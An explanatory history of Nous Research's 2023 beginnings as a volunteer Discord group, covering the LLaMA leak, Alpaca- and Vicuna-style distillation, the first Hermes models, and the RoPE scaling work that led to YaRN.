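# How Nous Research began: a volunteer AI group on Discord in 2023

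## Open language models up to spring 2023

Nous Research is a US company that makes AI agents and language models whose weights anyone can download. Two volunteers first used the name in 2023 for a shared hobby project, and a private group on the chat service Discord formed around it.

The two of them started with a language model that Meta had built and trained it a little further on text that an OpenAI model had written. Hobbyists had been training existing models further for years, but doing so on text written by another model caught on only in March 2023.

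A base model is a language model that only predicts what text comes next. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison gave the example of "The first man on the moon was", which such a model completes, though not always correctly. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights (or parameters), billions of numbers used to turn input text into a prediction. The weights of Meta's smallest LLaMA model fill a 13.48-gigabyte file. A model has open weights if anyone can download and run that file, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. Fine-tuning trains existing weights further on a smaller, chosen set of text. For example, a general model fine-tuned on Edgar Allan Poe's stories starts to write like Poe.

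Instruction data is fine-tuning text that pairs requests with good answers, and it is used to turn a base model into an assistant. In Willison's example, a base model needs the prompt "Here is a poem about pandas:" because a poem would plausibly follow. After tuning on instruction data, it responds to "Write me a poem about pandas!" People can write these pairs, or another AI model can generate them, in which case they are called synthetic data. A thousand cooking questions with ChatGPT's answers would be one example. Training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. On the podcast Practical AI, Karan Malhotra, one of the two volunteers, compared it to a person who has spent ten years on engineering and five on AI teaching a beginner only the condensed knowledge needed to start work.

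### Hobbyists before LLaMA

Malhotra gave that interview after Nous had become a company and raised seed money, so his brief account of the early scene is from memory. He says he started with GPT-2, a model whose weights OpenAI released openly in 2019, when he stumbled on a Colab notebook and used it to make versions that wrote like Poe and H. P. Lovecraft. Colab is a Google service that lets people with ordinary home computers run heavy AI programs on Google's servers. It had already hosted one hit, AI Dungeon, a text adventure from December 2019. Publishers Weekly (2020) reported that Nick Walton coded the game with GPT-2 as the storyteller and shared it free through Colab.

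OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020 but kept its weights private. It offered access through an API, which let customers' programs send text to the model and get text back. Malhotra and others were used to changing the model itself, and he remembers them wondering how they would go on.

Connor Leahy told the Open Source Initiative's podcast that he was stuck at home in the pandemic when a paper on training very large models appeared, and he suggested to others on a machine-learning Discord server that it might be fun to try. Someone replied, "This, but unironically." In July 2020, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao, whom EleutherAI lists as its founders, opened their own server to replicate GPT-3 in the open. They called it LibreAI and soon renamed it EleutherAI, from the Greek for liberty. In the group's first retrospective (EleutherAI, 2021), one member describes collaborators from across the world,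 most of whom had never met or went by pseudonyms.

Leahy called computing power the biggest bottleneck, and the group got it without paying. Google's research programme lent it TPUs, Google's own AI chips. From early 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave offered graphics processors in return for thanks, a distilled version of the eventual model and the publication of its weights. EleutherAI released GPT-Neo models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021, after the files had sat on hard drives for months. In June it released GPT-J-6B, which has 6 billion parameters. According to the release message, GPT-J performed on par with the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which is much smaller than the full 175-billion-parameter model.

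A second community tuned models for KoboldAI, a program for writing stories and playing text adventures with a language model. Malhotra names this community among those he and others learned from. According to KoboldAI's documentation, users can run a model on free Colab, on a high-end graphics card at home or more slowly on an ordinary processor, or they can use a commercial API. They can also import their old AI Dungeon games. A KoboldAI list of models credits hobbyists by handle, including Mr Seeker, who tuned GPT-Neo on novels, and Haru, who made a 6-billion-parameter chatbot using text from internet chatrooms. In *The KoboldAI Horde*, dbzer0 announced a server that passes one member's request for text to another member's machine, so people without a powerful graphics card could use someone else's.

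In March 2023 EleutherAI announced that it was forming a non-profit research institute. It explained that most contributors could not sustain cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour job, and that over twenty regulars now did research full-time. Leahy and Black had already left to found a company. EleutherAI was therefore a mixed precedent for a research group formed in a chat server. Its pseudonymous volunteers had published models that were downloaded more than 100,000 times within months, but many of the core people had then moved on to paid work elsewhere. EleutherAI had also needed donated supercomputing because it trained its base models from scratch. Nous could skip that step and build on base models that Meta had already trained.

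### LLaMA and the leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, with versions of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Malhotra says that until then, hobbyists were stuck for a while with passable models "like Pythia". He has the order slightly wrong, since EleutherAI also dates Pythia to 2023, but his description fits the models of 2021.

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) explain in *LLaMA* that a small model can perform well if it is trained on more text than earlier scaling research recommended. That research looked at how best to spend a fixed training budget, and recommended about 200 billion tokens (word pieces) for a model of 10 billion parameters. It left out the cost of running the model afterwards. A small model trained for longer uses its training budget less efficiently but is cheaper to run. Meta's team found that its 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a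 trillion tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model, which ran on a single data-centre graphics processor, beat GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks. It scored 78.1 against GPT-3's 60.5 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, but only 79.2 against 78.9 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending to a scene.

Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) set out a noncommercial research licence, with access granted case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories. Meta did not intend the model for hobbyists. The restriction lasted about a week. On 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, a torrent (a file for peer-to-peer downloading) appeared on the forum 4chan. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, a Meta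 spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but stood by the release strategy. Fortune (2023) reported that the company would continue with open research.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the public but accessible to every malicious actor who looked for it. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta should have foreseen this. They acknowledged that giving outsiders a full model allows research and testing that closed systems do not (U.S. Senate, 2023). But they objected that a company can correct or restrict a model it hosts, while copies on the internet remain available to anyone, including fraudsters. That permanence was what attracted hobbyists who remembered GPT-3.

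But LLaMA was a family of base models. In notes that Willison quotes, Meta told users to phrase a prompt so that the answer they wanted would be its natural continuation. He called this "an enormous usability problem".

### Alpaca and Vicuna

On 13 March 2023, seventeen days after Meta announced LLaMA, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford presented *Alpaca*, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that followed instructions. They had made it for less than $600, and they described how to reproduce it.

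They began with 175 requests and answers that people had written for an earlier project, Self-Instruct. A script put three of these, picked at random, at the top of a numbered list and had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation, continue the list to twenty. In the prompt, which Willison reproduces, they asked for varied verbs and answers under 100 words, and ruled out tasks a text model can't do, such as setting a reminder. Repeating this thousands of times produced 52,000 different instructions with answers. The OpenAI fees came to less than $500, or just under a cent per record. Malhotra recalls that GPT-3.5 wrote the original 175 examples too, but according to the Stanford page, humans wrote them.

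Each record has three fields. The instruction states the task, the input supplies any material to work on, and the output is the answer from text-davinci-003. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning with Discrete Fourier Transform* (2024) reprints a record that uses all three. In many records the input is empty, as in the second one below, from *AlpaGasus* (2023), a study in which ChatGPT graded Alpaca's data.

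| Field | Record with an input | Record without an input |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Transform the following sentence into the passive voice. | Answer this true or false question: The capital of France is London. |
| Input | I bought a book. | None |
| Output | A book was bought by me. | False. |

The Alpaca format was simple enough that two strangers who used the same three fields could combine their records in one file and train on all of them. Malhotra credits the format with opening the field to everybody.

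Fine-tuning on the 52,000 records took three hours on eight A100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors, and cost under $100. The five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89. This is weak evidence that the two were equal, because the students were judging their own model, each test was a single question and answer, and the makers of a later model, Vicuna, thought the questions were too easy to distinguish good chatbots. Taori and colleagues themselves reported that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003. For instance, it wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Its answers were also shorter than ChatGPT's, which they attributed to text-davinci-003's shorter outputs, though the 100-word limit in the prompt must have contributed.

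The Stanford group barred commercial use for three reasons: LLaMA's licence forbade it, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models to develop competitors, and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures. The group also soon closed the public demo. In their letter, the senators attributed the closure to incorrect and troubling answers, while the group cited hosting costs and weak content filters, and said the demo had mostly served its purpose. The group withheld the weights while it asked Meta for guidance, but the data and training recipe stayed public, so anyone with the leaked LLaMA could train their own version.

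Vicuna came out on 30 March, from students and professors at Berkeley and four other universities. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. Humans had written the requests and ChatGPT the answers, often over several turns, whereas Alpaca's data had only single questions. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost around $300. The claim that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality rested on GPT-4's scores for answers to 80 questions, an evaluation the makers called "fun and non-scientific". That label was fair, because the scores depended heavily on which model Vicuna was compared with. GPT-4 gave Vicuna's answers 638 points in the comparison with ChatGPT and 704 in the comparison with Alpaca. The group published the weights for noncommercial use but did not release the dataset.

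### What one graphics card could do

Malhotra says the people who became Nous had laptops, or at most an Nvidia 3090 or 4090, gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory. The day after the leak, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*, a user reported loading the smallest LLaMA in about 22 gigabytes. The model's 6.7 billion parameters take up about 13 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. A free program called llama.cpp soon stored them at 4 bits each, which shrank the file to about 4 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Willison had not yet seen a robust test of how much this reduced the model's quality.

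Training a model takes more memory than running it, and the Stanford recipe still required eight data-centre graphics cards. But it used them for only three hours, or 24 processor-hours in total. LMSYS estimates that Meta used 82,000 processor-hours to train the 7-billion-parameter base model. A hobbyist could rent or borrow 24 processor-hours, then try out the resulting model on a graphics card at home.

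The only other thing needed was data, which anyone with an OpenAI account could now generate for about a cent a record. Malhotra's idea was to repeat Alpaca using only GPT-4's answers, and a Twitter user called Teknium had already started doing the same.

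## Spring 2023: two volunteers and the first Hermes model

Malhotra, who goes by Karan4D online, expected that generating a dataset with GPT-4 would be "a little expensive" but would give him a better model than Alpaca. At the time he was working with Open Assistant, a project of the non-profit LAION to build an open chatbot. The people there had some processors and, he told Practical AI, did not mind him using them to develop new models. So he wrote to Teknium and proposed that they combine their data and train a model together, since each had GPT-4 answers in Alpaca's format and Malhotra had a little computing time.

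Changelog's *Karan Malhotra* dates that interview to 6 February 2024, about nine months after the events. The pair's dated files on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, can be used to check his memory.

### A fine-tune of a fine-tune

Their first joint model was GPT4-x-Vicuna. They used their own data to fine-tune the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, itself a LLaMA model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations. The change log of Nous Research's *GPT4-x-Vicuna-13b-fp16* (2023) shows that Teknium opened the repository on 6 May 2023, Malhotra uploaded the weights the next day, and Teknium added a description on 13 May.

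In the model card (the description published with the model), Nous Research wrote that the dataset contained about 180,000 instructions, "all from GPT-4". The model was trained on eight A100 processors, with five passes over the data. The data included GPTeacher, which Teknium had made, and the Nous Research Instruct Dataset, which Nous credited in the card to Malhotra and a contributor called huemin. At least one other person was already supplying data, then, although Malhotra later described Nous at this stage as just two people.

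The card also credits a sponsor, Redmond AI, for the computing and doesn't mention Open Assistant. Malhotra may have used Open Assistant's processors for early trials and Redmond AI's for the final run, or he may have mixed up the two when he spoke. He probably had access to the machines, since he uploaded the weights.

Malhotra called the result "okay". One problem was that Vicuna, the starting model, had already learned refusals from ChatGPT, even though the pair had deleted refusals from their own data. They promised in the card to build a new version on a cleaned Vicuna. Malhotra says they then decided they would probably do better with plain LLaMA, which had never learned ChatGPT's refusals.

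### Nous-Hermes-13b

According to the change log of Nous Research's *Nous-Hermes-13b* (2023), Teknium uploaded the model on 3 June 2023 and finished editing its card two days later. The card, reproduced in Nous Research's *Nous-Hermes-13B GPTQ*, lists Teknium and Karan4D as having led the training and data selection. It again credits Redmond AI with providing the computing power.

Nous trained Hermes on over 300,000 instructions, with answers "almost entirely" from GPT-4. Much of this data came from people outside the group. Microsoft had published two of the datasets, the Camel-AI project had published questions in biology, physics, chemistry and mathematics, and individual hobbyists had contributed sets for programming and general requests. Nous added GPTeacher and two unpublished datasets, Nous Instruct and PDACTL, and kept Alpaca's format for all the data.

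Malhotra remembered far fewer examples, at least 50,000 and maybe 100,000. He was probably counting only those the group had generated itself. Teknium later trained a variant, OpenHermes, on the same mixture without the two unpublished datasets. The Hugging Face card for *OpenHermes-13B* lists 242,000 entries in its training data. Subtracting those from 300,000 leaves about 58,000 unpublished examples, which is within Malhotra's range. Including GPTeacher would raise the group's own share. The 58,000 figure is rough because the original total was "over" 300,000 and Teknium also filtered refusals out of the OpenHermes data.

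Training Hermes took more than 50 hours on eight A100 processors, or a little over 400 processor-hours. Touvron and colleagues report 135,168 hours on the same type of processor for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, so Nous added about 0.3% to the computing Meta had already done. Meta's training would have taken nearly two years on the eight processors used for Hermes. At the rate Stanford paid to train Alpaca, the Hermes run would have cost around $1,700, a small sum for a sponsor. That estimate leaves out any failed attempts and the fees for GPT-4.

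On the card, Nous called Hermes "state-of-the-art" and said that it "rivals GPT-3.5-turbo in performance across a variety of tasks", without naming the tasks. GPT-3.5-turbo was the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. In July, Nous released another version of Hermes, which Nous Research's *Nous Hermes Llama2 13b* describes as Llama 2 trained on "the exact same dataset". According to the OpenHermes card, the July version averaged 70.00 on a group of seven common-sense and reading tests, 36.57 on a set of reasoning puzzles and 37.20 on AGIEval, which uses questions from admission exams. The card compares these scores only with those of OpenHermes, so they don't show whether either Hermes rivalled GPT-3.5-turbo.

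Users posted mixed reviews in the discussions on the first model's Hugging Face page. One urged everyone to try it. Another complained that in GPT4All, a desktop chat program, Hermes consistently lost its memory by the fourth question, while GPT4-x-Vicuna did not. Nous had gone back to plain LLaMA, so Hermes may have lacked some of Vicuna's training on longer conversations, which single questions in Alpaca's format could not replace.

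### What a model learns by imitation

In May 2023, between the two Nous releases, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley published a test of this way of training, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers, using from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of data.

They built two datasets. The broad one combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from an existing research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. The narrow one imitated Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of ten from the test.

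About 70 paid raters then compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They judged around 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4 showed the same trends as a judge, though it favoured ChatGPT slightly more. Scores on Natural Questions looked very different. ChatGPT scored 31, and the LLaMA models scored as follows:

| Starting model | No imitation data | Broad ChatGPT data | Data in the style of the test |
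|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The broad data made both models worse at factual questions. Adding more of it did not improve results on tests of general knowledge and programming, while using a larger base model did. The narrow data closed just over a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and nearly two thirds for the larger one, but only on the kind of question it contained.

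The models did pick up ChatGPT's style from the broad data. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained imitation model and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explained the difference between two machine-learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a closing summary, but ChatGPT was mostly right and the imitation model was completely wrong. A rater who didn't know the subject could easily have missed the errors.

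Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of fine-tuning data, roughly a thousandth the size of a base model's training data. They think fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to draw on knowledge it already has. They also found that imitation models learned ChatGPT's way of declining requests, a habit Nous was trying to filter out.

The researchers did not test Hermes, and its training data differed from theirs in ways that could matter. GPT-4 was a stronger teacher than ChatGPT, and the science, mathematics and programming sets were more like their narrow data than their broad data. But Hermes had the same 13-billion-parameter base model, and raters' enthusiasm for such models had proved poor evidence of what the models knew. The card's claim of a "low hallucination rate" (few invented facts) therefore needed a supporting measurement, which Nous did not include.

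OpenHermes was trained without the group's two unpublished datasets, so comparing it with the Llama 2 Hermes gives a small test of how much that data contributed. On average, OpenHermes scored 0.36 points higher on the common-sense tests, 0.18 higher on the puzzles and 1.64 lower on AGIEval. Each of the eight AGIEval scores has a standard error of roughly 2 to 3.5 points, so even the largest change could be chance. Tens of thousands of extra GPT-4 answers apparently made little difference to these scores, as one would expect from the Berkeley results.

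Fine-tuning can still raise test scores when the data suits the test. Touvron and colleagues briefly tuned their 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on instructions, following a Google method that drew largely on existing academic tasks. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, rose from 63.4 to 68.9.

Later distillation transferred more than style. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples from its reasoning model R1, most of them worked solutions to problems. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 55.5% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, on which OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 9.3%. The starting model already had extensive training in mathematics, and the data concentrated on reasoning, which are the conditions under which Gudibande and colleagues expected imitation to work.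 Still, the strong result makes their title too sweeping for distillation in general, though the title remains a fair warning about models like the first Hermes.

### The suspicion about benchmarks

Malhotra says people told the pair they must have trained Hermes on the benchmarks, because it was doing too well. A model that has seen the test questions during training can score highly by remembering the answers. He says they replied "what's benchmarks?", since they were enthusiasts with no academic background.

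If true, that answers a charge of deliberate cheating, but test questions could also have got in by accident, because Nous had pooled data from many people and any of them could have included some. The suspicion was hard to dispel because the datasets were unpublished and outsiders couldn't check them.

OpenHermes, which was trained without the private data, scored about the same as the Llama 2 Hermes on two groups of tests and only slightly lower on the third. Test questions hidden in the private data are therefore unlikely to explain much of the Llama 2 model's performance. The same is probably true of the first Hermes, which used the same data. The public datasets could still contain test questions, but anyone can search them.

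### OpenAI's terms

The Stanford group had barred commercial use of Alpaca partly because OpenAI's terms banned using its models to develop competitors. Hermes depended even more heavily on OpenAI's best model. One of the podcast's hosts asked Malhotra whether licensing worried him.

His main answer was that Nous gave its models away. It did not sell anything made with GPT-4's outputs or plan to, and he advised others against doing so, out of respect for companies that had spent heavily on their models. He said "good for them" if someone else built a product on a Nous model, but Nous would not take on the liability. Meanwhile, the group was learning techniques that it could use commercially once a strong model came with permissive terms. He thought the French company Mistral's terms might already be permissive enough.

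Malhotra also doubted that OpenAI would enforce its terms. He argued that companies with closed models had probably trained them on copyrighted material, and that a lawsuit would force these companies to disclose what they had trained on. He gave the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which had said that OpenAI made it. In his account, Google denied training on OpenAI's outputs, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about the denial on Twitter instead of suing. Malhotra stressed that these were his own opinions and that the company took no position.

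Giving a model away lowers the chance of a lawsuit, since there is no revenue to claim, but it doesn't settle whether Nous complied. The Stanford group described the restriction as one on developing competing models, and a free model that "rivals GPT-3.5-turbo" could well count as one. Nous also labelled both the Vicuna model and Hermes "gpl", after a free-software licence that permits commercial use, although Stanford and the makers of Vicuna had allowed only noncommercial use, as Meta's licence for LLaMA required. Malhotra may still have been right in his prediction about enforcement, even if Nous was in breach.

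### 2022 or 2023

Some accounts date the start of Nous to 2022, a year before these events. Schwartz (2025), in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*, reports that Malhotra described Nous as a research organisation created that year by volunteers who had met online. Wikipedia's *Nous Research* dates the informal founding to 2022 and the formal founding to 2023, but its only source for 2022 is Schwartz's article.

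The 2022 date is doubtful because the article says the volunteers began by tinkering with models such as Meta's Llama and Mistral's, neither of which existed that year. In the earlier interview, Malhotra said that "Nous Research", from the Greek word for intellect, was just a name he and Teknium used for their collaboration. That collaboration relied on Alpaca's format and GPT-4's answers. Stanford presented Alpaca on 13 March 2023 and OpenAI released GPT-4 the next day, so the collaboration can't have begun before mid-March.

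The GPT4-x-Vicuna repository, opened on 6 May, is the earliest dated evidence of the two working together under the Nous name. Hugging Face lets users move a repository to another account, however, so it may have been under a different name on that date. Nous Research's list of releases starts on 21 July 2023 with the Llama 2 version of Hermes and omits both models from the spring.

The name and the project therefore date from the spring of 2023, most likely between mid-March and early May. Malhotra may have been speaking more loosely when he said 2022, since he and several later members had been experimenting with open models for years and could have known one another online by then.

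## Summer to winter 2023: how the Discord group worked

After the first Hermes came out in June 2023, people started asking Malhotra and Teknium whether they could join Nous Research. Malhotra told Practical AI that there was nothing to join, because Nous was still just the two of them and a name. So they opened a private Discord server and brought in people they thought were cool, starting with about 10 members.

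The group grew to about 40 people. Some of the newcomers were 16 or 17 and had never been to college, but were very good with transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Others were in their mid-thirties, had well-paid jobs at big technology companies, and wanted somewhere to experiment. Malhotra also mentions older men who had already founded and left a company. Members saw only each other's handles and profile pictures, and he says they didn't know one another's names, races or genders.

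### Work areas and access

Members could sign up for one of four areas. People in data synthesis looked for new ways to generate instruction data, and people in training worked on training settings and new model designs. The third area was agents, programs in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks by itself. The fourth was simulation, a speculative area for future work. Malhotra expected each area to build on the one before it, but the group did little work on simulation.

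This arrangement was workable for forty people. As the server grew well beyond that, Nous sorted members into tiers. A newcomer saw perhaps two channels. A developer role opened many more, for general technical discussion. Members who did good work in one area, or already had a reputation in it, could get that area's role and see the channels for its current projects. Long-standing members saw nearly everything and passed news between projects. Nobody could choose their own role, though Malhotra says the atmosphere was relaxed and people still worked across areas.

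His reason for the tiers was that Nous wanted to protect its research until release, and much of it was not yet released. Outsiders could therefore download finished work such as Hermes, but could not watch Nous make it or see all of its training data.

### How Quesnelle joined

Jeffrey Quesnelle, a programmer known as emozilla and now a co-founder of the company, came to the group through a hobby project. In a 2025 interview, *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the human mind*, he says he grew up on "Choose Your Own Adventure" books but was a terrible creative writer, so he wanted a model to write such stories with him. The best model he could find at first had a context length of 512 tokens. LLaMA raised that to 2,048, but ChatGPT had about 4,000, and he couldn't see how open models would catch up.

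Quesnelle remembers halving the numbers that LLaMA uses for word positions and finding that the model could handle twice as much text. He posted the trick on LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models themselves. Bowen Peng, who posts as bloc97, then sent him charts from a similar but more advanced method, and they began working together. When Quesnelle also posted about it on Twitter, Teknium invited him to a Discord server for researchers, which had about 30 members. He recognised all their names from open-source AI and felt he had joined the inner circle.

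Quesnelle probably joined between June and 21 July. His Reddit post responded to work from June, and Nous Research lists the Llama 2 version of Hermes as released on 21 July. In that model's card, Nous named Teknium and Emozilla (Quesnelle) as leading the fine-tuning and data selection, whereas in the June card it had named Teknium and Karan4D. If he joined in that period, the server reached about 30 members within seven weeks of the first Hermes.

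Quesnelle says this server "eventually became the Nous Research Discord", which suggests the group existed before the name. The model files support Malhotra's order of events, since GPT4-x-Vicuna already had the Nous name in May. Both accounts can be right if the server had no fixed name at first.

The new Hermes used the same data as the old one, but its average rose from 68.8 to 70.0 on the common-sense tests, from 32.8 to 36.6 on the puzzles and from 35.4 to 37.2 on AGIEval. The gains must have come from the new base model, Llama 2, or from changes in the training. Nous trained this version on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, the full context length of Llama 2. Nous also thanked winglian, the developer of the free training program Axolotl, for help with training problems. Malhotra says he had nothing to do with Hermes after the first model, yet the July card lists him as a collaborator, presumably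 because he had supplied some of the data.

### How LLaMA keeps track of position

The group's main research result, YaRN, grew out of the halving trick. The trick relies on how LLaMA represents word order, using a method called rotary position embedding, or RoPE. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) explain this method in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, a paper from Meta.

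For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key to get a score, which determines how much the second token influences the first. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, each list has 128 numbers. RoPE groups these into 64 pairs, treats each pair as a point on a flat surface, and rotates the point around the centre by an angle that depends on the token's position. For pair j, numbered from 0 to 63, the angle at position m is

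m × 10,000^(−2j/128) radians.

The score between a query at position m and a key at position n depends on their positions only through the distance m − n. A phrase therefore works the same way at the start of a text as in the middle.

The pairs rotate at different speeds. The first completes a circle about every 6 tokens, while the last takes about 54,000, so it turns less than 14 degrees over 2,048 tokens. In a longer text, the slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training.

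Chen and colleagues found that LLaMA's predictions suddenly became much worse with longer contexts. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a collection of books, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 7.2 with 2,048 tokens of context and over 1,000 with 4,096. Training it on longer texts for more than 10,000 batches increased its usable context only to 2,560 tokens.

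### Dividing the positions

The simplest fix is to divide every position by a scale factor s, the new context length divided by the old one. Extending the context from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 makes s equal to 2. Positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and position 4,096 becomes 2,048. Every angle is now within the range used in training. Half-positions did not appear in training, but they lie between positions that did, and the model adapts to them quickly.

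Chen and colleagues called this method position interpolation and used it to extend LLaMA's context to 32,768 tokens with 1,000 steps of training. At that length, the 7-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 6.77, better than the original model's at 2,048 tokens, because a longer context gives a model more to base its predictions on.

But division also slows the fast pairs, which the model uses to tell neighbouring tokens apart. When s is 16, the first pair turns only 1/16 of a radian per token.

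### Raising the base

Peng's alternative was to leave the positions alone and change the 10,000 in the formula, known as the base. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, give the new base as

b′ = b × s^(d/(d−2)),

where b is the old base and d is the length of each list. With s at 2 and d at 128, the base rises from 10,000 to about 20,221. The first pair keeps its speed, because its exponent is zero and any base to the power of zero is 1. The exponent d/(d−2) makes the last pair turn exactly half as fast, as it would with divided positions. The pairs in between slow down by gradually increasing amounts.

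Peng called the method "NTK-aware", after the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how neural networks learn. Researchers had used the theory to show that networks struggle to learn fine detail when their input lacks fast-changing components.

The method works well on a model without further training, but some middle pairs still rotate slightly past the angles seen in training, so users have to set s higher than the stretch they want. In tests on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, perplexity at 4,096 tokens was 5.97 with s at 2 and 3.84 with s at 4. EleutherAI also reports that after fine-tuning on longer texts, models with a raised base did worse than models with divided positions.

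### YaRN

YaRN, short for "Yet another RoPE extensioN method", sets each pair's speed according to how many circles the pair completes within the original context length. Peng and Quesnelle reasoned that a pair that completes many circles can only indicate how far apart two tokens are, so its speed should stay the same. A pair that never completes a circle has a different angle for each position in the text. Its angles must stay within the range the model has seen, so YaRN divides its speed by s.

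For LLaMA, they left a pair unchanged if it completed more than 32 circles and slowed it fully if it completed less than one. They partly slowed the pairs in between, with more slowing for those that completed fewer circles. At 2,048 tokens, this leaves 17 of the 64 pairs unchanged, slows 23 fully and slows 24 partly.

YaRN also multiplies the scores between tokens by a constant, which concentrates the model's attention on the highest-scoring tokens. The constant is (0.1 × ln s + 1)², so scores rise by about 14% when s is 2 and 63% when it is 16. Peng and colleagues found this formula by fitting a curve to the values that worked best on LLaMA models, and have no theoretical derivation for it. The adjustment needs no extra computing, because a program can build it into the rotations in advance.

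The table gives perplexity for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on mathematical texts, with s at 2 and no fine-tuning.

| Method | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.05 | Not given |
| Divided positions | 4.36 | 3.90 |
| Raised base | 4.08 | 5.97 |
| Treatment by frequency only | 4.12 | 3.71 |
| YaRN | 4.07 | 3.67 |

Fine-tuning allowed much longer stretches. The team trained Llama 2 for 400 steps on book extracts of about 64,000 tokens, with s set to 16. They lacked the computing power for a separate run at 32, so they trained the finished model for another 200 steps at that setting. The resulting model worked at 128,000 tokens, although it had not been trained on texts that long. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the two stages took 384 processor-hours, slightly less than the first Hermes.

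Peng and colleagues report in their abstract that YaRN needs 10 times fewer tokens and 2.5 times fewer training steps than previous methods. In their direct comparison, stretching Llama 2 to 8,192 tokens took 400 steps with YaRN and 1,000 with divided positions, with almost identical perplexities of 3.35 and 3.34. This supports the figure for steps, but in that test YaRN also used only 2.5 times fewer tokens.

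The YaRN paper concludes that the method has "no downsides" compared with dividing positions. But the YaRN models lost some ability compared with the original Llama 2. The 13-billion-parameter version's score on the MMLU exam fell from 55.8 to 51.9 after its context window was extended to 128,000 tokens. Both model sizes could find a five-digit number hidden in filler text more than 99% of the time, but that is much easier than following an argument through a long document.

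### Who found what

The YaRN paper credits the idea of dividing positions to Chen's team at Meta and, independently, to a hobbyist called kaiokendev. Just before releasing their own paper, Chen's team had learned of a blog post in which kaiokendev described stretching LLaMA to 8,000 tokens, and they acknowledged kaiokendev too. The YaRN paper credits raising the base to a Reddit post by bloc97, and treating frequencies differently to a change that bloc97 submitted to Quesnelle's code on GitHub.

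Quesnelle's first contribution was to make s change with the length of the text. *NLP • LLM Context Length Extension*, an online guide, reproduces the Reddit post in which he proposed this. A fixed s makes the model worse on short texts that don't need stretching, so Quesnelle kept the exact positions for the first 2,048 tokens, then recalculated s as the text grew. He tried this with divided positions and then with Peng's raised base.

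That post, as given in *NLP • LLM Context Length Extension*, conflicts with his 2025 interview, in which he said he had stumbled on halving the positions and didn't mention kaiokendev or Meta. In the post, he wrote that kaiokendev had "first posted about linearly interpolating RoPE", and he was already comparing his results with Peng's method. Quesnelle may have tried halving on his own, since several people had the idea at about the same time, but kaiokendev published it before him. Quesnelle had no reason to hide this in 2023, and even released a model with kaiokendev and Enrico Shippole. The YaRN team used that model as their example of divided positions when they compared training steps.

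YaRN appeared less than six weeks after the Llama 2 Hermes. Emozilla uploaded the first model on 29 August, according to the change log of Nous Research's *Yarn-Llama-2-13b-64k* (2023), and a 128,000-token version followed two days later. In the card for one of the models, bloc97, theemozilla and colleagues credit the first two with the methods, Shippole with the training, and honglu2875 with some of the writing and testing. The last was Honglu Fan, of EleutherAI and the University of Geneva. In an early version of the paper, Peng and colleagues printed some of their Reddit, GitHub and X handles alongside their real names.

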